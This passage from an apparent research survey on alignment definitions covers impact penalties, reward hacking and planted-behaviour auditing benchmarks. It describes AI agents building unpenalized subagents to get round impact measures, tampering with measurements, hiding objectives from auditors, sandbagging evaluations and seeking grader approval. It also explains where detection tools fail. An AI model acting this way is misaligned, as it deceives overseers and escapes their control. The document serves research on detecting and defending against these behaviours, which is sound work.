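The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what people want. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated rewards made agents in small grid worlds behave cautiously and still do their tasks. This is attractive in a partial definition because it seems to avoid the question of what people value.

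Suppose a warehouse agent would gain 5 points of ordinary reward by taking over all the site's machinery. On the only auxiliary reward, it could achieve 10 if it did nothing and 40 if it controlled the machines. With λ = 2, the penalty is 2 × 30/10 = 6, so taking over gives a total of 5 − 6 = −1 and the agent leaves the machines alone.

Suppose the agent can build a second agent that has the same task but no penalty. The second agent takes over the machinery and stops the first from using it. If the first agent could still achieve exactly 10 on the auxiliary reward, its penalty is zero, and it gets the full 5 points. An unrestricted agent then controls the site, which is what the penalty was supposed to prevent.

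Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes how an impact measure can miss power that belongs to another agent, because the formula measures only one particular agent's power. Utility indifference, which Armstrong also proposed, has a similar gap for machines that the agent programs.

The second agent may limit what the first can achieve. If its takeover reduced that from 10 to 4, the penalty would be 2 × 6/10 = 1.2. But the second agent can promise to make up the missing 6 whenever the first asks. Armstrong's *Appendix* describes such an arrangement, in which the first agent never asks. The promise still counts because the formula depends on what the first agent could achieve, not on what it does.

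It is unclear how much such promises would constrain the second agent. With many auxiliary rewards, it might have to keep a lot of resources ready for requests that never come. That could make the loophole less worthwhile, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

One possible repair is to measure changes in the state of the world, whoever causes them, against a world in which the agent had never acted. The second agent's takeover would then count in full. But with this baseline, an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have been smashed if the agent had never acted.

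*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) improves other parts of the method. It replaces the attainable utilities with arbitrary scores and adjusts λ while the system is in use, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This helps designers who don't know how strong the penalty should be. In the warehouse, though, the original formula sets the penalty for building the second agent at λ × 0, so no value of λ would deter the first agent. Adjusting λ after the takeover would be too late, because the second agent has no penalty.

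Nayebi uses a version of AUP as the low-impact term in the five-part design for corrigible agents. This version compares the expected value of the auxiliary utilities before and after an action, given the agent's beliefs. But Nayebi's theorem covers only new agents with the same five terms, so designers would have to rule out the second agent in the warehouse some other way.

### Optimization of a proxy: when two rewards can be hacked

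Researchers often use "reward hacking" loosely for any case in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues gave it an exact meaning. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the total under the proxy. The two functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

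J₂(π′) > J₂(π) and J₁(π′) < J₁(π).

Switching from π to π′ improves the proxy but makes the actual outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are *unhackable* on that set.

This standard is hard to meet. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only in trivial cases, where one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order.

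Suppose a robot can do nothing, clean the kitchen or clean the whole house:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the whole house | 3 | 3 |
| Toss a coin: nothing or the whole house | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, even though the proxy puts the three actions in the right order. If the robot stops tossing the coin and always cleans the kitchen, the proxy rises from 1.5 to 2 and the true reward falls from 1.5 to 1.

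The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards it might collect, where each weight depends on how often the policy collects that reward. For each reward function, there is therefore a direction in which small changes to the weights increase expected reward fastest. Unless two reward functions have the same direction, some small change raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

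So keeping a system close to a trusted policy is not enough to make the rewards unhackable. If the robot initially chooses each action a third of the time, it can raise the probability of cleaning the kitchen by 2 percentage points and lower the other two by 1 point each. The proxy reward then rises by 0.01 while the true reward falls by 0.01.

If the robot is restricted to three policies (doing nothing, cleaning the kitchen or cleaning the whole house) and can't choose among them at random, the two rewards in the table become unhackable. Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. For this robot, one such proxy gives the three policies rewards of 0, 2 and 2. It never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it rewards cleaning the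 kitchen and cleaning the whole house equally.

These examples also show that the definition is a poor guide to safety. The pair in the table is hackable, but a robot that fully optimized the proxy would clean the whole house, which is the best possible outcome. With the unhackable proxy, the robot could get the highest score by cleaning only the kitchen, losing two thirds of the true reward. The definition covers whether two rewards can ever rank two policies in opposite order, but not how much harm this does or whether training is likely to exploit it.

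In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition of reward hacking that is closer to the harm. They start from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking happens when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the cleaning robot in the table isn't reward hacking. They also proved a lower bound on a policy's true reward, which depends on its proxy reward, the strength of the correlation, and how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. So staying close to a trusted policy still limits the damage, even though it can't rule out every disagreement between the two rewards.

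This fits Gao and colleagues' experiments better, since the harm there came only after a period of improvement. But the guarantee requires knowing how well the proxy tracks the true reward, which is hard when people can't evaluate the answers.

### Useful precision or false assurance

In all three cases, the definition was precise enough for people to prove that it failed. If Burns and colleagues had said only that a model's beliefs should "hang together", the Banana and Shed results could have looked like an unlucky choice of prompts. Because they wrote down the loss, two lines of algebra are enough to show that no amount of extra data would make it single out knowledge. The first version of ARC's matching sampling principle was also precise enough for people to prove that it failed, since it allowed an explanation simply to contain the answer.

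The subagent loophole is similar. An agent that builds an unrestricted successor clearly isn't "low-impact" in the informal sense, but the informal term doesn't help anyone build a low-impact agent. Attainable utility preservation uses a formula, so researchers can trace the loophole to the decision to measure only the first agent's power. The theorem about reward hacking helped in a different way, by showing that a proxy which could never mislead a flexible learner would have to rank policies exactly as the true reward does. Researchers therefore had to look for limits on the damage from imperfect proxies.

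The opposing view is that a precise target can make people overconfident. A probe with a loss of 0.02 sounds like a measured result, even if it has learned to recognize Alice's opinion. Canavan and colleagues worry about this because people would most want unsupervised methods where they have no correct answers to check against. If a company used one to detect an AI breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice, and the method didn't work, the failure could go unnoticed until something went catastrophically wrong. Good results on standard benchmarks would be weak evidence that the method works, since those benchmarks lack many of the difficulties it would meet in use.

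Formal guarantees carry the same risk. Nayebi writes that once the five terms are in place, the remaining work is the "ordinary ML task" of data coverage and generalization. But getting a system to generalize correctly to cases that people can't judge is a large part of the alignment problem, so the theorem could easily reassure readers more than it should.

Such failures seem a good reason not to use these definitions to certify systems as safe, but a weaker reason not to use them in research. A vague target can also create false confidence, and it is harder to refute. The risk of false confidence is probably greatest before anyone has seriously tried to break a new definition. For contrast-consistent search, that took about a year, and a company relying on the method in the meantime could not have detected the problem from the loss. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on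 datasets that contain the difficulties the methods are supposed to overcome.

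## Testbeds in which the right answer was planted

When researchers have no correct answers to check a method against, they can build a *testbed with planted ground truth*, an experiment in which they put in the hidden fact or behaviour themselves. A method "detects the problem" if it finds what they planted, so they can score the method without defining deception or misalignment. The Banana and Shed prompts were a small test of this kind.

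This definition excludes problems that nobody planted, including the ones people most want to find. A testbed's usefulness therefore depends on how closely its planted problems resemble those that arise on their own.

### Real and fake diamonds

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes an early testbed built at Redwood Research. In *measurement tampering*, an AI interferes with several measurements so that a result looks good when it isn't. The benchmark tests whether anyone can detect the tampering, while a causal diagram can show whether an agent would gain from it.

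Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the *trusted* examples, people understand what is going on and the measurements always match the truth, but in the *untrusted* examples the measurements are sometimes wrong. An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the good outcome happened and a *fake positive* if it didn't. Training can use the texts and measurements from both sets, but not the true answers for the untrusted set, because nobody would have those in practice.

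The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Suppose a method gives three real positives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake ones 0.7 and 0.3. There are six pairs, and the real positive scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.7, so the result is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. A method that only predicted the measurements, even perfectly, would also get 0.5, since both kinds of example have the same measurements.

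The dataset closest to the SmartVault consists of short Python programs. Each creates a vault with a diamond in it, and then a "protector" and a "robber" take turns making changes. Three measurements follow: how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector alters the code that reports shininess and prints the description, and the robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, so all three measurements still look right.

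Methods train on 5,000 trusted programs, half of which still have the diamond at the end, and 20,000 untrusted ones:

| Untrusted programs | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Real positives | 40% | 8,000 |
| Fake positives | 10% | 2,000 |
| All measurements negative | 35% | 7,000 |
| Measurements disagree | 15% | 3,000 |

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 templates for easy actions, which never lead to successful tampering, and 76 for hard ones. The trusted programs use only the easy templates. The measurements are wrong for 2,000 of the 10,000 untrusted programs that look safe.

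The other three datasets are less like a vault:

- In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit and may deceive its auditor. GPT-4 also predicted what the auditor would find and judged whether the money was really there, so the "true" answer is GPT-4's opinion.
- Another asks whether a text has some property, using measurements made after a model has rewritten the text. Roger and colleagues themselves call it "very artificial and convoluted".
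- The last asks whether a piece of code is correct, with test results as the measurements. For example, a function that should add two numbers might double the first one instead. It would still pass if the only tests were 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

### How the methods did

Roger and colleagues compared each method with a ceiling, the score of a probe trained on the true answers. One of the simple baselines was to train on the trusted examples and hope that the result generalized to the rest, which is the builder's first strategy in the ELK game. One of the more elaborate methods looked for signs of failed tampering. If a thief fools only two of three sensors, the sensors disagree. The method learned what such cases look like inside the model, then searched for the same signs in cases where all the measurements agreed.

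Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamonds, and three did on the stories. The paper's results section says no method came close to the ceiling on either dataset, but its discussion says some almost matched it. On the stories, some probes trained on the trusted examples scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the fakes higher. Looking for failed tampering helped on the rewritten texts too, though it stayed well below the ceiling. No method beat the simplest baselines on the code.

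The results are mixed, and the failures are hard to interpret. Neither the rewritten texts nor the code contains cases in which a failed attempt leaves strong evidence behind. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the methods had a real weakness or the datasets were unlike real tampering. Nothing in the benchmark was trying to avoid detection either, because the examples were fixed in advance. An AI in training might learn which kinds of tampering a detector misses.

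### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, planted the answer in the model rather than in the data, as the tampering benchmark does. They trained language models to answer correctly if the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and to make a particular kind of mistake if the name was Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob's answer is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, so for 23 + 45 the model should accept 68 for Alice and 78 for Bob. They trained eight base models on each of twelve such datasets, which produced 96 quirky models.

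The most important test imitates the ELK problem. Researchers train a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's prompts, and then test it on the hardest quarter, using only Bob's. The probe could have learned from Alice's prompts either whether a statement is true or what the model is about to say. The two are the same on those prompts, just as the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training example, but they differ on Bob's because the model's output follows his mistakes.

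Most probes turned out to track the truth, especially in the middle layers of the network. Mallen and colleagues measured this as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, which is the floor, and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best method recovered 75 percent of the gap, a score of about 0.79. Contrast-consistent search was meant to be trained on all the data, but it recovered only 15 percent of the gap that way, compared with 54 percent when trained on Alice's easy questions.

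This is encouraging for the strategy of training on easy questions, and the worst-case argument couldn't have provided this kind of evidence. But the models learned the correct answers and Bob's errors in the same round of training, with a name indicating which to use. Such a model could quite naturally work out the truth first and then adjust it for Bob. A model that had learned to mislead people in some other way might not work like this.

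Mallen and colleagues also tested a simple form of anomaly detection, the approach ARC had turned to after ELK. They trained the detector only on Alice's easy questions. It then distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a very high score of 0.95, though it may have been responding partly to the unfamiliar name.

### Auditing games

With quirky models, the researchers know what kind of error to look for. But in an *auditing game*, one group trains a model with a hidden problem, and investigators have to find out what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that exploited errors in the learned reward used to train chatbots and concealed this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. In another game, from UK AISI, some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and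 none of ten detection methods reliably identified them.

Even when the answer is planted, researchers have to decide what counts as finding it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour, and tested it on a replica of the model from the 2025 game. With the add-on, the model described 16 of its 52 planted or related behaviours, compared with 2 without it. It never mentioned the objective behind them all, which was to get a high reward. The add-on's 31 percent success rate would therefore fall to zero if success meant identifying that objective.

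The add-on produced claims of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 percent of responses from the UK models and 15.8 percent of responses from models with other hidden problems. The difference could help an auditor decide which model to examine more closely, but it is far from enough to diagnose a model's problem.

### Secret-keeping models

Games with human teams are expensive, and a team can't replay a game once it knows the answer, so researchers have started using AI auditors. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

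A follow-up from some of the same researchers, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), uses three families of models that keep secrets. One conceals a word, another follows a coded instruction without revealing it, and the third tailors its advice to the user's gender while denying that it knows it. A smaller AI auditor has to guess the secret.

Before scoring anything, the researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets. They gave the third family of models two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, which the questions did not reveal. An untrained model did about as well as chance. The secret-keeping models did nearly as well as an untrained model that had been told the gender.

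With the best methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs, the auditor correctly guessed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. For the secret word, nearly every method failed when the auditor asked directly. Methods that used the models' internals helped, but less.

In an earlier draft, the researchers had trained two of the families on their secrets without mixing in ordinary conversations. This left such a strong mark on the models' internal activity that methods for reading it looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. The researchers then retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones. The secret was the same in both versions, so the scores changed because of how they had planted it.

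### AuditBench

AuditBench was designed to measure this dependence. It has 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and then hidden in two ways, which gives 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours are easy to see, such as flattering the user or becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. Others appear only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, arguing against AI regulation when somebody mentions a specific law, or inventing citations about AI safety.

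Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model had shown the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of the models not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest. They confirmed that every model still showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

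The investigator is another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about what is wrong. It succeeds if any guess matches the planted behaviour. This criterion is generous, since an investigator that listed the same ten common faults every time would sometimes be right by luck. The investigator makes 16 attempts on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

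With plain chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. With the best tool, which used a second AI to produce many varied inputs, it succeeded 58.0 percent of the time. Almost all of the improvement came from models trained on documents, where the success rate with the tool was 86.6 percent after the milder training against confession and 82.6 percent after the stronger. Half of the models were trained on documents, so the average for the other half, which were trained from demonstrations, must have been about 31 percent.

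The hardest group was the models trained from demonstrations and then more strongly against confessing. On these models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team that had tested its tool only on document-trained models could easily have believed it had nearly solved the problem.

A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the investigator. For the model that becomes peppier, one tool's summaries directly described the growing enthusiasm, but the investigator read it as sycophancy and guessed wrong. That tool supplies transcripts of automatically generated conversations. With it, the investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts to identify a habit of deferring to users who are wrong, up from 17 with plain chat. But it identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, down from 60, apparently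 because it relied too much on the transcripts. An AuditBench score therefore measures a tool together with a particular investigator, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable one.

Later tools have done better, at least on some of the models. Shenoy and colleagues report 59 percent for their add-on, against 53 percent for the next-best tool they compared. The current version of AuditBench gives its own best tool 58.0 percent, so the real lead may be small. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports 83 to 91 percent for a tool that pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty, up from 42 to 44 percent without it. These results cover only the document-trained models, which were already the easier half. In AuditBench's own tests, a tool based on the same idea made the investigator worse.

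### Whom a model sides with

Researchers can also plant a belief in a model, rather than a behaviour, and see how the model acts on it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this to find out whether models from Apollo Research and OpenAI's experiment were trying to please their grader. They call a model *reward-seeking* if it has some idea of what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. Turner had argued that training needn't produce such a model, and with this definition researchers can address the question by experiment.

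Watching a model's ordinary behaviour isn't enough to tell whether it wants to please its grader or do the task properly, because both motives lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards good work. Changing one of the model's beliefs isn't enough either. Suppose a model reads in many documents that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and starts using them more. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users like them, or it may use them simply because it has read about them so often.

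Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against somebody else. They train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and the developer prefers ordinary loops. A second copy reads documents that say the opposite. The *grader gap* is

(how often the first copy uses comprehensions) − (how often the second copy does).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second uses them 30 percent of the time, the gap is 50 points and the model follows the grader. A model that follows the developer might have rates of 20 and 90 percent, for a gap of −70 points. A model that follows neither would have a gap near zero, however often it used comprehensions.

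They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of capability training, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other.

The pattern also held for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept this promise much more than the early version's did. Such a model could do well on an honesty test by guessing what the test was for.

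Since nobody knows how reward-seeking o3 is, Højmark and colleagues tested their measure on models with a planted disposition. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its reward. This version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a second model, which Redwood thought had learned the habit less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the favoured authority each time.

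This is one of the more convincing uses of planted answers, because the researchers calibrated their method on them before applying it to a model whose disposition nobody had planted. The definition still leaves out why a model wants the grader's approval. A model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid being retrained would both have a large gap, though the second is probably more dangerous. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a LessWrong post about the work, one of the researchers suggested that the method could also measure sycophancy or secret loyalties, but said they had hardly explored this.

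### Whether planted behaviour is too easy to find

The best evidence that planted behaviour can be unrealistically easy to find comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models, some their own and some from other researchers, each trained for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model on the first few words of random web pages and compared its internal activity with that of the same model before this training. The difference revealed the subject of the training, even though the web pages were unrelated to it.

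An AI investigator that could see this difference and ask five questions identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models. An investigator that could see the difference but ask no questions identified the subject for 82 percent, and one that could ask fifty questions without seeing the difference did so for 39 percent.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few such traces or none. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting: if every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the input. Unwanted behavior learned during ordinary training would presumably leave no such traces, so a method that relies on them would miss it.

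Mixing in unrelated text is a partial remedy. One unrelated example for every ten about the planted subject weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the investigators usually failed. But the mixing also made some models learn the planted fact less well, and Minder and colleagues can't rule out other, unnoticed artefacts.

AuditBench mixes its demonstrations with ordinary conversations, but Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may still be easier to audit than ones whose problems arose on their own. They don't know which way of planting comes closest to a future model, so they recommend testing on many, which seems right. If planted behaviour is easier to find, a high score may mean little, but a low score should worry us more, because it is hard to be confident in a tool for finding unknown problems if it doesn't help with known ones. However, a planted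 habit and a natural one could work differently inside a model, and a tool that scores low might be better suited to the natural one.

### Whether the model believes what its builders intended

The planted answer itself may also be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares some trained "deception" to that of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors, with no idea what its owner thinks. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever it sees a certain name may have a similar reflex. If researchers label its wrong answers "deceptive" and build a detector that finds them all, they still won't know whether the detector works on an AI that plans to mislead people.

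Training on documents is supposed to give models real beliefs, which would make such labels more trustworthy. But to check whether the training worked, researchers need the same methods they would use to find out what any other model believes. The paper cites work by Stewart Slocum and colleagues, who found that such documents sometimes fail to implant a belief, and that implausible beliefs are harder to implant. Training the model to hide the belief makes it harder to verify, because it removes the most obvious evidence that the model has it.

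This affects the contrastive experiment too. A large grader gap is hard to explain unless the documents changed how the model sees its grader. A small gap could mean either that the model doesn't care about the grader or that it never believed the documents.

The best reply is to plant beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says. The model that denies knowing its user's gender still gives advice that depends on it, so researchers can confirm the belief without the model admitting to it. The paper on deception detectors describes this approach as promising, though the approach limits which beliefs can be studied.

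Checks like these matter even when the builders have done their own. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a detection method on seven of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B, after filtering the models by how clearly they showed their planted behaviour. If an auditor finds nothing in a model that barely shows its planted behaviour, the auditor may be right. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the faults Llama already had, so an investigator could also find a real problem and get no credit because nobody had planted it.

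### Testing on behaviour that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also tried their method on problems that nobody had planted. The method retrains a small part of a model on blatant examples of some behaviour, on the theory that a model that already tends towards the behaviour will learn it more easily. Using a large automated search, an earlier team had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

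When Kane and colleagues retrained 5 percent of the available weights, the model made 64 percent as many false claims about code as it did after full retraining. For the other two behaviours the figure was zero. The method therefore agreed with the search without needing the prompts the search had found.

This answers the complaint about planted behaviour, but the correct answers must then come from another source. Here they came from a search, and finding no angry outbursts doesn't prove that the model never has them. Kane and colleagues also had to choose which behaviours to test for, and they haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. A problem that nobody has thought of would have neither a planted answer nor an earlier search to check against.

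## What a usable definition must minimally provide

Each target discussed so far is precise in some respects and vague in others. Cryptographers have had longer to learn which kinds of precision matter. Until 1982, people could trust an encryption scheme only because clever attackers had failed to break it. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what encryption should achieve, which let researchers start proving that schemes achieved it.

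In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, the cryptographer Rogaway (2004) argues that definitions help even without proofs, partly because they make attacks easier to find. The US National Security Agency once published a scheme meant to keep messages both private and authentic. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, which he credits to having a definition of that combined goal.

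### Eight requirements

A definition has to say what kind of thing it applies to. Rogaway advises settling this before saying what makes such a thing good. For example, a pseudorandom generator is any function that stretches a short string of bits into a longer one. A function that turns every 100-bit string into 200 zeros is a generator, but a bad one, because its output is easy to tell from random bits. In alignment, the thing might be a model, a training method, or a model in a particular deployment. The deployment can matter because a model that is safe without internet access may be unsafe with it. Jha and colleagues point out that people often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as about the property they want it to have.

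The definition must also classify clear cases correctly, though it can leave others open. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith discusses an AI whose written rules imply that it should lie about its safety when a terrorist questions it. If the people who wrote the rules never thought of this situation, it is hard to say what they intended. But if the rules happened to imply that the AI should kill everyone, they clearly didn't intend that. Carlsmith thinks preventing flagrant cases would solve much of the problem, since unclear ones often have less at stake. Some unclear cases might still matter enormously, and people would then need a sharper definition, or an AI that extends the concept as they would.

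A usable definition must rule out trivial solutions and be achievable without giving up usefulness. Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved only if people build superintelligent agents, keep control, and can safely get the main benefits. Never building such agents would "avoid" the problem rather than solve it. Without the benefits condition, locking a superintelligence in a box and never using it would count as a solution.

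Cryptographers also have to guard against definitions that are too loose or too strict. Rogaway (2019), in *An Obsession with Definitions*, describes conditions that stop a scheme from satisfying a definition without doing what the definition is meant to require. On the other side, an attacker who has a message encrypted and then has the result decrypted will see the original message, as should happen. A definition that counted this as a break would be too strict, because no scheme could satisfy it.

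The definition must state its assumptions. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a failure reflects a flaw in the method or only the conditions of the test. Stated assumptions can still be unrealistic. Rogaway notes that even cryptography's standard model leaves out the power that real computers use and the radiation they leak.

A system must not be able to meet the definition by influencing the standard that the definition refers to. In ARC's account of its agenda, Winer distinguishes making the world good from making the user think it is good, and calls this a real technical problem. People can also shift the standard by choosing it after they see the results, as in Großmann's Transformer example. Judging by consequences also leaves open how long to wait for them.

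For a definition to be usable, some evidence must bear on whether a system meets it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) quotes a common definition of alignment that covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but notes that scientists mostly don't know what coherent goals or values current systems have, if any, so research in practice deals only with behaviour.

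In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) replace a single objective with a collection of specific requirements, and ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets others. Independent tests can check this, because a system that fails at least 1 percent of a large collection has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 requirements picked from it at random. But they acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture what people want is still an open problem.

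Finally, meeting the definition must imply something about harm, though it can't imply that no harm will occur. Großmann notes that an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Carlsmith's definition deliberately implies little about harm. One developer could solve the problem in his sense while another developer's rogue AI was already loose.

### Three uses with different needs

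People use definitions to refute proposals, to divide work among researchers, and to assure others that a system is safe. Only the last use seems to need a definition that meets all eight requirements.

| Requirement | Refuting proposals | Dividing work | Assuring others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what it applies to | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Right in clear cases | Needed for clear failures | Needed | Needed |
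| Compatible with usefulness | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Not trivial to meet | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| States its assumptions | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Safe from influence | Not needed | Can be a separate problem | Needed |
| Evidence bears on it | A described situation is enough | Needed | Needed |
| Implies something about harm | Only that the failure is bad | Can come from the wider argument | Needed |

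A definition can be useful even if a switched-off AI would meet it, because researchers can still use it to show that other proposals fail. A standard that no proposal can meet is less useful, because researchers learn little from the failures.

UK AISI uses safety case sketches to divide work. It looks for gaps in the argument and passes them to specialists, who can mostly work in parallel without understanding the whole case. This only works if the pieces are small. A reader commenting on the agenda observed that researchers can hope to formalize a notion smaller than the whole alignment problem because they can assume good background conditions. A notion as large as the whole problem is too hard to "formalize first and apply second". The reader gave "systematic human error" as an example, since every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of people. The reader thought such notions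 would have to be built up gradually or taken from other learned processes.

UK AISI responded by narrowing the notion. It assumes people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions, and looks for a debate protocol that reports uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could change the answer. This is still a big assumption about people, but theorists can work with it.

The parts of a definition must also work in combination. For decades, cryptographers who wanted messages to be both private and authentic combined a method for each. According to Rogaway, nobody defined the combined goal until 2000, even though some ways of combining the methods don't work. Similarly, developers who train a model to be honest and then train it to accept shutdown should check that it is still honest after the second round of training.

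### What safety engineers say about assurance

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare AI safety cases, including the debate sketch, with those in industries like aerospace and nuclear power. They mainly object that in the AI cases, developers call a system safe to deploy because they couldn't find anything wrong with the finished product. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because they passed tests. A safety case should begin with development and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise it risks becoming "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

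Feakins and colleagues also have complaints about definitions. One influential framework covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and they ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only above that threshold, or only in a scheming superintelligence, and who decides. In one template, the claim that an AI poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Developers in other industries can derive specific safety requirements from regulations and standards, which frontier AI largely lacks.

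The paper's example starts from the claim that a system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It then lists controls for two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction, during development, at deployment and afterwards. This clearly improves on testing the finished model. But the paper describes deceptive alignment as "defined with less certainty", so the method still depends on a definition that nobody has.

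Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for each stage, such as a "pretraining safety case", because the stages affect one another. Assurance therefore conflicts with researchers' wish to divide the work into problems they can solve separately, because a regulator has to judge the whole system.

A definition can supply the measure of risk, but somebody must still decide how much risk to accept. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it would rule out every system. British safety regulation instead requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so developers can stop when the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

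Clear criteria will matter more as AI does more of the research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even without intending sabotage, because much alignment work lacks clear success criteria and people make systematic errors when judging it.

### Testing and repairing a candidate

The definition "the system never takes an action its user would veto if fully informed" is already good enough to refute some proposals. It refutes the camera scheme, which fakes a video of the diamond, because any owner who knew about the fake would veto it. The definition needs several repairs before it can serve the other two uses.

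"System" is vague, so suppose it means one model with a fixed set of tools, and that every message or tool use is an action. The verdict then no longer applies once the developer updates the model or adds a tool.

Requiring a "fully informed" user is too strict, because such a user would know which shares will fall tomorrow. An honest investment assistant would then violate the definition whenever it was unlucky. We can instead give the user only the information the system had when it acted, but then somebody has to find out what that information was, which is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

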